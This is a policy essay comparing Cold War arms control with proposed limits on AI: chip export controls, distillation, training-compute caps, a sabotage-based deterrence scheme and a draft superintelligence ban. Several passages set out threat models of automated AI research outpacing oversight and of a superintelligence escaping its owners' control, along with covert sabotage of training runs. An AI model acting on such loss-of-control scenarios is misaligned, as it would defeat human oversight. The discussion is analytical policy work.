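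Some officials wanted these weapons mainly as bargaining chips, to be developed and then traded away. In 1973 Elliot Richardson, Laird's successor, asked the Joint Chiefs whether Trident and the B-1 gave the United States enough leverage, or whether they could propose another programme. That September two of Kissinger's aides, Philip Odeen and Helmut Sonnenfeldt, wrote that the greatest leverage came from Trident, the B-1 and the sea-launched cruise missile, which were already under way. They added that the Pentagon had not faced the fact that it would have to accept limits on some of these programmes. James Schlesinger, by then defence secretary, thought American leverage came instead from the threat of a general build-up.

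In October 1973 the Soviet Union proposed banning long-range missiles on aircraft and new kinds of submarine missile, which would have stopped Trident. The Pentagon refused to limit any of its main programmes.

Weapons developed as bargaining chips tend to become weapons their owners want to keep. A rival will make concessions only if it believes the weapon is coming, and the best way to convince it is to have a real programme, with a budget and officers who want the result. By the time the rival is convinced, the owner has found uses for the weapon. In 1975 Schlesinger described how 50 or 60 sea-launched missiles could strike Murmansk if the Soviet Union invaded Norway, and he told the National Security Council that "we cannot abandon these types of weapons".

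By then cruise missiles were blocking the next agreement. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Ford and Brezhnev had agreed on equal ceilings of 2,400 long-range launchers and bombers, 1,320 of which could be missiles with MIRVs. The Soviet Union dropped its demand for compensation for American nuclear forces based near its borders, a concession emphasized in a press briefing in the Ford Library's collection. But the two governments had also agreed to count missiles carried by bombers if their range exceeded 600 kilometres. The Soviet Union thought this included cruise missiles, while the Americans said it meant only ballistic ones.

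In August 1975 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Kissinger that his government could not accept "11,000 free warheads" on American cruise missiles that the ceiling did not cover. Adding that many would have more than doubled the number of long-range warheads the United States then had. The Americans wanted to count the Backfire, a Soviet bomber that could reach the United States on a one-way flight. Brezhnev refused, insisting that he did not intend it for that purpose.

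In January 1976 Ford discovered that part of his own side's offer was to limit weapons the navy did not want. The Pentagon had proposed counting cruise missiles on surface ships under the MIRV limit, in a package that would also count the Backfire. At a meeting on 21 January, Admiral James Holloway told Ford that the navy had no programme for putting cruise missiles on surface ships. Ford said he was "dumbfounded". Holloway explained that the Pentagon had included the missiles in the limit to help kill the idea. Ford left office without a new agreement.

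Carter then cancelled the B-1 and proposed putting air-launched cruise missiles on existing aircraft instead, including the old B-52s. This made the cruise missile, which some officials had wanted as a bargaining chip, central to the bomber force and even harder to trade away.

### What SALT II tried to cap

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II on 18 June 1979. It built on the Vladivostok numbers and closed several of the gaps left in 1972:

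| | Vladivostok, 1974 | SALT II, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400 | 2,400, falling to 2,250 |
| Missiles with MIRVs | 1,320 | 1,200 (at most 820 of them ICBMs) |
| Missiles with MIRVs plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | Not settled | 1,320 |
| Warheads on one missile | No limit | 10 on a new ICBM, 14 on a submarine missile |
| Long-range cruise missiles per bomber | Not settled | An average of 28, but 20 on existing types |
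| Long-range cruise missiles on ships, submarines and land | Not settled | None deployed before 1982 |

The Vladivostok ceiling allowed the United States 2,400 launchers and bombers, well above the 1,976 that Kissinger had counted in American plans in October 1974. He thought that building up even to 2,200 would be expensive and unnecessary, but he held out for equal numbers because he expected an outcry at home over unequal ones.

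The limits now covered cruise missiles, but loosely. A country with 1,200 MIRV missiles could also have 120 bombers with long-range cruise missiles. If these were B-52s, they could carry 2,400 cruise missiles, far fewer than Dobrynin's 11,000. The country would have to give up one MIRV missile for each additional bomber. But replacing a three-warhead Minuteman with a B-52 carrying twenty cruise missiles added seventeen warheads, so the treaty still rewarded a shift towards cruise missiles.

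The rule for missiles launched from ships, submarines and land was strict, but it barely constrained the United States because it expired before the country expected to have the missiles ready. In February 1976 Donald Rumsfeld, Schlesinger's successor, had suggested a similar arrangement, in which the United States would deploy none before 1980 while talks continued.

Days before he signed SALT II, Carter approved full development of the MX, a large ICBM with ten warheads. The treaty allowed each side only one new type of light ICBM. Senate conservatives still objected, as Maurer notes, that the treaty failed to limit the size of the Soviet missile force. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside, and the Senate never voted on it.

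### Did the steering work?

The best evidence for the strategy is Dobrynin's complaint to Kissinger. The Soviet leadership, he said, had hoped to announce large cuts in military spending at the next Party Congress, but American cruise missiles would force it to pay for more air defence and a cruise missile programme of its own, neither of which it had planned. Dobrynin was an ambassador in the middle of a negotiation and had every reason to exaggerate. Still, this competition probably was expensive for the Soviet Union, which had an enormous border to defend against missiles that its radars could hardly detect.

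Maurer also cites the 1991 START treaty, which required the Soviet Union to dismantle half its heavy missiles. The United States had no heavy missiles and made no similar cut. Maurer credits these unequal terms partly to the new American missiles of the 1980s. That may be right, but a Soviet government in its last months had other reasons to make concessions.

The record on MIRVs is worse. Kissinger had told Congress that the American lead in warheads would last for the term of the Interim Agreement even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. It did last until 1977, but the Soviet Union successfully tested its first MIRV in August 1973, fifteen months after the signing, and the lead then shrank quickly.

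American planners had also underrated how much MIRVs would help a country with large missiles. The biggest Soviet ICBMs could carry about eight times the weight that a Minuteman III could. With a single warhead on each missile, much of that capacity went into a bigger explosion, but MIRVs allowed it to be used for eight or ten warheads, against the Minuteman's three. The United States had kept the competition open in a technology where it led, but which made the Soviet Union's main asset more valuable. When Kissinger suggested in August 1974 that the Soviet Union might have more launchers in return for an American lead in MIRVs, Schlesinger replied that MIRVs were "a lot of crap" without accuracy and payload to match.

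The American lead in air-launched cruise missiles was also short. The first American squadron was ready at the end of 1982, and the Soviet Union had a comparable missile in service by about 1984.

Maurer's first rule allows for this, since he accepts that limits may become more desirable once rivals catch up. But the rival's interest in limits changes too. Kissinger supported a freeze on MIRVs only in 1973, when the Soviet Union was about to get its own. A leader that follows the rule will tend to miss the period when a ban is still possible, and can later get only a high ceiling, such as 1,320 MIRVed launchers.

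Cameron thinks the new weapons helped hold American alliances together, though he regards their military value as highly contestable. West Germany and others had agreed to forgo nuclear weapons on the understanding that the United States would defend them, and Washington had long told them that its forces were better than the Soviet ones. "We can't now say that that doesn't make any difference," said Seymour Weiss, a State Department official. If the allies had lost confidence, some might have built their own nuclear weapons. This is a serious argument, although it could justify almost any weapon that allies found impressive. It also does not address Thomas Schelling's 1985 complaint that negotiators had argued over numbers while neglecting the advances in accuracy and speed that made a first strike more tempting.

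That complaint applies much more to the MX than to Trident submarines or air-launched cruise missiles. The MX put ten accurate warheads on a missile that an enemy might destroy in its silo. Trident submarines were very hard to find, so they gave neither side a reason to hurry in a crisis, and air-launched cruise missiles would take hours to arrive.

### Why the other side signs

If an agreement steers competition towards one side's strengths, the other side needs a reason to accept it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* lists four possibilities. One government may trick the other. A politically weak leader may need a deal on almost any terms. The two sides may each gain something different, as Japan and the United States did over battleships and Pacific bases in 1922. Or they may disagree about how the competition will turn out.

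The last of these depends on at least one side being wrong. Suppose each government cares only about coming out ahead in the permitted weapons. If American officials put their chance at 70 per cent and Soviet officials put theirs at 60, both will sign, even though the two chances cannot add up to more than 100 per cent. SALT I probably involved some of this optimism on both sides, along with a real exchange. The Soviet Union got more launchers, kept its large missiles and stopped the American missile shield. The United States kept its lead in warheads and accepted no limits on its bombers.

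An agreement that rests on a misjudgement is hard to repeat. In 1972 the Soviet government could leave MIRVs unrestricted because it was already developing its own. In 1975 it had no comparable cruise missile programme, expected to do badly, and would not sign until the treaty covered cruise missiles. Both sides will accept leaving a category of weapons unrestricted only if each expects to do well enough in it to prefer competing there to having no agreement, though neither has to expect to win.

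Weaker states often have less reason for confidence in arms control. The Peace Research Center Prague's *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control* summarises a statistical study by Tobias Risse, who found that smaller countries with a major power as a rival are less likely to support arms control, while rivalry made no substantial difference among major powers. He argues that major powers can shape the talks to spare their own weapons.

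A government can also change what its rival expects to happen if there is no deal. Maurer, in *Future European Contributions to Arms Control*, advises European countries to build up first and negotiate afterwards, because competition gives an adversary a reason to make real concessions. Ground-launched cruise missiles eventually became a bargaining chip in this way. The United States began basing them in Europe in 1983 and gave them up four years later in the treaty that also eliminated the Soviet SS-20s aimed at its allies.

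## Limits on AI chips and training: where the effort goes instead

Since October 2022 the United States has barred companies from selling China the most advanced chips for training and running AI. These export controls are the nearest thing in AI to an arms limit with several years of results. Chinese developers have responded by training models more efficiently, buying Chinese chips, renting or smuggling American ones, and training their models on the outputs of American models (distillation).

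But China never agreed to the controls and received nothing in return, so its government has no promise to keep and little reason to police its own companies. The closest naval parallel is the Versailles settlement, which the victors imposed on Germany. The controls are therefore a poor guide to how much two governments would cheat on an agreement that both wanted. They also bind only one side, so American companies keep training larger models that Chinese companies can learn from. A treaty that capped both countries would cut off that supply. The controls are better evidence of how far other things can replace chips, since that depends mostly on engineering.

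### A line that Washington can move

The 2022 rule defined a restricted chip partly by how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and then the H800, versions of its best chips with connections just slow enough to comply. Cruiser designers had likewise built up to the treaty limit of 10,000 tons. In 2023 the United States changed its rule to cover both chips. The naval powers had needed eight years and two more conferences to cap their cruiser fleets, because each had to consent.

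A government that can tighten a limit alone can also loosen it. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips for China with case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). One condition in the Federal Register text is that a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to users in the United States. This is a ratio, like those of 1922, but it has no fixed ceiling. If a seller's US shipments of a chip rise from one million units to two million, the number it may ship to China and Macau rises from 500,000 to one million.

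### Rented, smuggled and home-made chips

It is easier to control where a chip goes than who uses it. BIS (2026) requires a licence to sell advanced chips to a company abroad whose parent is headquartered in China. But a Chinese developer could rent time on a foreign company's chips in, for example, Malaysia. Representative Michael Lawler told Congress that the existing controls on physical exports did not apply to such rentals, and the House passed his bill to cover them.

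On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department acted by regulation instead. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China and several other countries must now identify their end users. Exporters also face new licensing requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the measure as an interim final rule aimed at third-party data centres. The US government had left this gap open for four years, although it could have closed it without anyone else's approval.

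Part of the reason may be diplomatic. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, sells Chinese customers computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, and American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. In November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Commerce had been late to restrict the sales. According to ABC News, President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Smuggling and renting have different implications for a future treaty, because smuggling is illegal and inspectors have to catch it, whereas renting was mostly legal because the drafters of the rules had not restricted it.

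China's own chips are a slower substitute. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, explains that China cannot make advanced chips cheaply or in large numbers because it cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. These machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, print the finest circuits. Some US senators want to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. However, every American chip that Washington keeps out of China leaves a customer for a Chinese manufacturer. If that manufacturer succeeds, the controls will have helped build an industry they cannot restrict. This is one argument for letting some chips through, as the January rule does.

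### Getting more from each chip

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Its engineers set aside part of each chip to manage communication, which helped them work around the slow connections between chips. This was a direct response to a limit, since a company with unrestricted chips would have had much less reason to do the work.

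*America First*, a commentary on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model, credits Chinese laboratories with several other techniques that have since become central to American models. A published method for training a model cheaply can help every developer, including the companies with the most chips. Naval competition had no close equivalent, since the US Navy gained nothing from a cruiser built in Yokosuka.

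A chip limit gives a laboratory a stronger motive to look for efficiency, but it also makes efficiency harder to find. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, notes that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. It points out that a shortage of compute makes experiments harder to run, and developers find better methods through experiments.

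### Distillation

In distillation, a strong model answers questions or works through problems, and developers train another model on the results. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a project that began with about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University translated them with another OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a developer pays for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it. In effect, some of the computing happens on American chips that the developer could not have bought.

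The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. American officials object to its scale and to the methods used to conceal it. According to Just Security, Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

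On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) of distilling American AI models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies' claim that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. The agencies say Moonshot drew on 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, and that companies spread their requests over many accounts, cloud providers and resellers to avoid detection. They think Beijing tacitly encourages this but does not direct it.

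It is harder to tell whether distillation explains China's progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, similarly thinks that outputs from leading models are an excellent way to start teaching a model to reason, but far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

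The quantities support the second view, though not decisively. If each of the 16 million exchanges with Claude produced 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), that would be 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 900 times as many, so distilled answers cannot have supplied most of what such a model learns. But the Shanghai project shows that a few thousand good examples can help, so a small share of the data might still account for much of a particular skill, such as writing code. The agencies' evidence shows that the campaigns were large, but measuring their effect would require comparing models trained with and without the American answers.

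Distillation also has limits. Reuters notes that it cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips, and the Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. It can help a follower catch up faster but offers no obvious way to get ahead.

### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that the best Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. Ahmed (2026) raised the possibility of a gap of up to nine months in a 27 November article, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

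Other measures make the gap look much smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) says Stanford's AI Index found a difference of 2.7 per cent between the top US and Chinese models. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent in October.

| | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
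| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models of any country, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Caixin Global, on Stanford's index | Top American and Chinese models | 2.7 per cent |

The percentages and the months may both be right. The open-weight models in the third row, which anyone can download, trailed by 8 points on Epoch's index, where OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scores about 152. That gap can be reported as "four months" or "about 5 per cent", but the percentage makes the models seem almost equal. Months are the better unit here because they show how long a limit delays a rival.

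That row also suggests the gap may be nearer four months than eight on some tests, since the best open-weight models are now Chinese. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published 35 benchmark results. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). But developers choose which benchmarks to publish. When British and American government testers examined the model's hacking abilities, they found it well below the latest leading models (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Seven or eight months is a reasonable overall estimate, though the gap varies a good deal between skills.

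Anyone considering a treaty needs to know how the gap between American and Chinese models would change if American companies slowed down, and even a perfect measurement of the current gap wouldn't show that. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) take up this question by separating what China can do with its own chips, people and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggling, distillation and espionage. Chinese developers would soon catch up with a paused American industry if most of their progress is home-grown, but they would slow down too if most of it comes from the United States.

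### What a cap on training leaves open

An export control limits how many chips a country has, and so restricts everything it might do with them. Many proposals for limiting AI would instead cap the compute used to train any one model. Developers could still improve their algorithms and data, so Finke expects AI to keep improving even if the cap is below the amount of compute they commonly use. This would be similar to adding warheads when the number of missile launchers is fixed.

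Work on data includes distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If a company trains a very large model before the cap takes effect and then distills it into smaller ones, each new model might comply, yet part of its ability would come from compute that nobody counted. A treaty could count the large model's compute as well, but inspectors would then have to know where a company's training data came from, which is much harder to see than a building full of chips.

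Developers can also use more computing power to run a model. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 20 per cent of the time and a computer can check the answers. If the attempts are independent, at least one of ten will be correct 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), without further training. This works less well when answers are hard to check or the model makes the same mistake every time. A company could also run thousands of copies of a permitted model at once. A training cap would not limit how much computing power companies use to run models. Chinese companies are limited by a shortage of chips, which keeps them from running models on the American scale.

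If better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every *h* months, then after *t* months a developer under a fixed cap can train a model that once needed 2^(*t*/*h*) times the cap. With a halving time of 8 months, that factor reaches ten after about 27 months (8 × log₂10). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. At that rate of improvement, a developer could match R1 about 27 months later with 4 × 10²³ FLOP.

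The figure of 8 months comes from a 2024 study of language models from 2012 to 2023, in which Ho and colleagues gave a range of roughly 5 to 14 months. In 2025, Ho and others used a broader measure of capability and found somewhat faster progress, broadly consistent with the earlier estimate. Much faster rates are possible for models that are catching up with others. In December 2025, Aaron Scher suggested in what he called a quick analysis that the compute these models need might fall sixtyfold in a year, a halving time of about two months. Six months seems a fair central guess from this evidence, but anything from two to fourteen is hard to rule out.

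| Halving time | Months until the cap permits what once needed 10 times as much | Months until 100 times | Where the cap must be after a year to hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 47 | 93 | 55% of its first level |
| 8 months | 27 | 53 | 35% |
| 6 months | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 2 months | 7 | 13 | 1.6% |

Governments would have years to revise a cap in the slowest case, but in the fastest, the cap would be obsolete before most treaties could enter into force. In either case, it would become obsolete far faster than any naval or missile limit did.

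The fastest rate probably overstates the problem for a treaty that bound everyone. Developers who are catching up can use the published methods and outputs of larger models, but under a universal cap nobody would be training those larger models. Researchers would also have to test their ideas on smaller models, and some improvements may show their value only at large scale. However, a cap would push the world's most talented researchers towards efficiency, because they would have little else to work on. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as training.

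### What the controls changed

Chinese developers would have pursued efficiency even without the export controls. Most of the progress that Ho and colleagues measured came before the controls began in October 2022, and much of it came from American companies that could buy whatever chips they could afford. Halving the cost of training is valuable to any developer. Beijing also has its own reasons to promote distillation. According to AsiaOne, it wants AI that is cheap enough to spread through Chinese factories. DeepSeek's work on coping with slow connections between chips looks like a product of the controls, but it is a small part of the total work on efficiency.

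It is less clear that a lack of chips held Chinese companies back. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in 2024 that low prices for advanced chips on Chinese markets mostly reflected weak demand, and that lifting the sanctions might change little overall. A lack of money also explains part of the tenfold difference in compute. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI's assessment of its GLM-5.2 model, so it could hardly have matched Anthropic's spending even if Washington had let it buy any chip.

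This argument has weakened over time. The stock market valued Z.ai at $7 billion when it listed in January 2026 and at about $65 billion in July, so the company can now raise far more money for chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had already said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

A rough calculation indicates how much delay the controls might have caused. Suppose that efficiency and each laboratory's computing power both double every six months, and that good methods spread quickly. A laboratory's effective compute then doubles every three months, so having half as many chips as a rival puts it three months behind, and having a tenth as many puts it ten months behind. The observed gap of seven or eight months is a little shorter than ten. Distillation or rented chips might explain the difference, but the estimate is far too crude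 to show that they do.

On the same assumptions, if the controls cut Chinese computing power to half of what it would have been, they account for about three months of the gap, and if they cut it to a quarter, about six. The delay grows if the controls also slow the rate at which China adds chips. So the controls probably slowed Chinese developers, but only by months. Anthropic, which competes with these companies, wants tighter restrictions that would lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Ferguson quotes its estimate that these would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. By the same arithmetic, an elevenfold advantage would give a lead of only about ten months, which may be why Anthropic also wants a crackdown on distillation.

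The shift from buying chips to using them better has made the competition harder to monitor. Governments can count chips and find large data centres, but a new training method leaves little that satellites can detect, and a developer who releases an open-weight model cannot take it back. More seriously, Ferguson fears that a government unable to buy the most advanced chips may be tempted to take control of Taiwan, which makes nearly all of them and which China claims. He thinks it might do so by asserting a right to collect customs duties there. China's claim to Taiwan is much older than AI, and an invasion or blockade could easily destroy the chip supply it was meant to secure. But even a slightly higher chance of war over Taiwan would be a large risk to take for a few months' lead.

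## Proposals to forbid superintelligence and allow other AI competition

A cap on the compute used to train a single model may be effective for only a few years, because developers keep learning to build more capable models with less compute. Some proposals therefore aim at superintelligence more directly. Since superintelligence does not exist yet, and inspectors who found it would be too late to prevent it, a ban has to cover some earlier activity, whereas the 1922 treaty could forbid a 40,000-ton battleship itself. The proposals differ mainly over which activity to ban.

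*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on threats of sabotage to prevent fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would ban large training runs and research that might make them unnecessary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes a milder measure, a law to delay the use of a much stronger model in building the next one. This would slow the approach to superintelligence without forbidding it.

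| | Forbidden | Left open | Where effort would probably move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage threats | Fully automated AI research | Military and commercial AI, chip-making, research led by people | Chip factories, drones, cyberattack, research with very few people |
| Draft agreement | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research towards superintelligence | Existing models and small new ones | Wider use of existing models, secret research |
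| Waiting period | Using a much stronger model to improve the next, for 60 to 90 days | Nearly everything else, subject to safety tests | Older models, products, safety work |

### Sabotage instead of a treaty

Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) argue that a government that sees a rival getting close to superintelligence will try to sabotage the project before it succeeds. If the rival keeps control of the superintelligence, it may be able to invent weapons faster than anyone can counter them, perhaps including a working missile shield, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Either outcome threatens the government's survival. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and think the leading AI powers are already in it.

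A government could begin by spying on developers' messages. It could then have hackers or insiders spoil a training run so quietly that the developer blames a software fault. It could escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then to missile strikes, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Burying a data centre would protect it from missiles, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars. They would like governments to agree not to bury data centres, and cite the ABM Treaty as an agreement that deliberately kept both sides vulnerable.

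The proposals single out fully automated research because of how fast it could be. Suppose one AI does world-class research at 100 times human pace, and its owner makes 10,000 copies. If the work divided neatly, the copies would do as much as a million people. The paper assumes only a tenfold speed-up overall, which would still fit a decade of progress into a year.

Short of this, the paper recommends that countries compete hard by securing their supply of drones, using AI in military command and cyberattack, building chip factories at home and making immigration easier for AI scientists. It says superpowers "can channel their competition into other arenas". In 1969 Gerard Smith used much the same image to warn about partial agreements.

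Some of the AI competition that these proposals would allow is also dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about a "flash war", in which a small AI mistake could set off reprisals before anyone can step in. They also worry that officers will approve whatever a machine recommends. They want a human to approve any serious escalation.

Cold War strategists generally thought that vulnerable cities helped keep the peace and that vulnerable missiles endangered it. MAIM treats data centres rather like cities, as valuable and left exposed by each side. But if a country runs its hacking systems and part of its military command on the same data centres, those data centres are also weapons. Whichever side disables the other's data centres first may escape much of the retaliation, so both have a reason to attack quickly in a crisis, as they did with missiles in silos. The paper recommends putting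 large data centres far from cities, which would save lives but would not remove the advantage of going first. Keeping military systems on separate, well-hidden computers would help more.

### Banning large training runs and the research behind them

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote their draft for a coalition led by the United States and China. It bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires monitoring of training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Training DeepSeek's R1 would have exceeded the ban, at about four times the limit. The draft therefore sets its limit below what developers have already done, whereas the 1922 treaty set carrier ceilings far above what navies had built. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a better large one.

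The draft also requires anyone with a cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, to keep it where inspectors can monitor it. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed perform about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days but would need five years to reach 10²⁴. A hidden cluster of that size could therefore evade monitoring but could hardly break the ban. Breaking it in three months would take about 320 chips, which fit in only about forty servers. The agreement therefore depends on knowing where almost all the world's advanced chips are.

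The draft restricts research because a cap on the size of each training run does not limit how many small runs a developer carries out. A thousand experiments of 10²¹ FLOP use as much compute as one run at the limit, but each is too small to be monitored. Together they might lead to a method that makes the limit irrelevant. The draft would therefore stop research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

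Restricting research goes further than Cold War arms control, since Smith's proposed freeze and the ABM Treaty both let laboratories carry on. Satellites could observe flight tests but not an engineer working out an idea, and they cannot observe a researcher using a few chips either. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and spies, and would surely miss some of the work.

A ban can still have an effect if it doesn't catch everything. American missile-defence research shrank after 1972 because the results were unlikely to be used, and some AI research would stop for the same reason. But missile defence had only one customer, the government, while a cheaper way to train a model is useful to almost any company with computers. The money and engineers that stayed in AI would mostly go into building products around existing models and running more copies of them.

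Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt could work, because armed forces want exactly the abilities it would forbid, such as hacking. They also think states will break such a treaty if nobody threatens force. They disagree with Scher, Abecassis and colleagues partly about what should come first. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues start with the agreement, while *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes threats and inspections as the groundwork for agreements that states can enforce.

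### A 90-day wait

Amodei rejects a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the five parts of his outline for a federal law. The first three would require companies at or near the frontier to assess risks before training or internal use, submit to outside testing, and give evaluators the same access as an employee. The fourth would make a company wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. The fifth would block models that reach certain levels of ability without matching gains in safety and security.

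Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). The company can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time.

A wait costs less time than its length suggests, because researchers can carry on with the older model. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast, a wait of *w* days costs *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days. Suppose the next model takes 180 days of research at the old pace:

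| Speed of research with the new model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the old pace | 90 days | 97 | 120 | 135 |
| Ten times the old pace | 18 days | 31 | 72 | 99 |

The rule therefore restrains a company most when AI is speeding up research most. A company in the second row could build twenty new models in a year with no wait, but only three or four with a 90-day wait. At present the rule would probably slow a company less than the first row implies. According to The Straits Times, the nonprofit METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, but a company that waits can still use its previous model for research. A 14-day wait probably sets Anthropic back by less than a week.

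Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models might follow once AI starts improving itself in earnest. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, while six 90-day waits would add at most 18 months. Amodei defends the wait on the grounds that even a short one stops a new model from starting on its successor at once, and that Anthropic may lengthen it. Häggström is right about the 14 days, but his objection is much weaker against the law Amodei wants.

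The word "significantly" could also create a loophole. If a law counted a 20 per cent improvement as significant, a developer could improve its model by 15 per cent five times and double its ability without having to wait. Cruiser designers similarly built ships up to the treaty limit. Regulators could close this loophole by comparing each model with the last one that went through a waiting period. The exemption for safety work is harder to tighten, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably often makes it more useful too.

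Anthropic's delay of its next model gives some evidence of where effort goes when a company waits. The company has put off the first stage of training by at least six weeks. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that over 100 staff are moving to safety-related work, joining dozens who had already moved. The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Effort shifted towards something safer in this case, but Anthropic chose the delay and wanted its staff to do this work. A company that waited only because the law required it would more likely assign its staff to products, or to whatever research the law allowed.

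Competition probably explains why Anthropic chose 14 days rather than 90. Amodei calls even a six-week delay "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law binding all American companies would remove that worry at home, but they would still face Chinese competition. If American companies each released two models a year, and every 90-day wait set them back 45 days, they would lose about three months a year from a lead of seven or eight months over Chinese developers. The lead would last two or three years if Chinese developers did not slow down as well, and longer if they depend heavily on American models.

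In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Amodei's answer, which is that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei particularly wants tighter export controls. The existing controls have probably gained only a few months, but tighter ones might allow a year or two of waiting.

### A cruiser did not become a battleship

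A navy that built forty cruisers was no closer to having another battleship. A few ships, such as those of Japan's Mogami class, were designed so they could move up a category, but most permitted ships stayed in the category they were built for.

Permitted AI work is different because much of it also prepares for superintelligence. A company can train a model on many of the same chips it uses to serve customers. A method that makes a coding assistant cheaper can make an automated researcher cheaper, and the assistant can write the code for the next training run. Sales of these products pay for more chips. Even if every country obeyed a ban on fully automated research, ordinary competition would keep shortening the time needed for a breakout.

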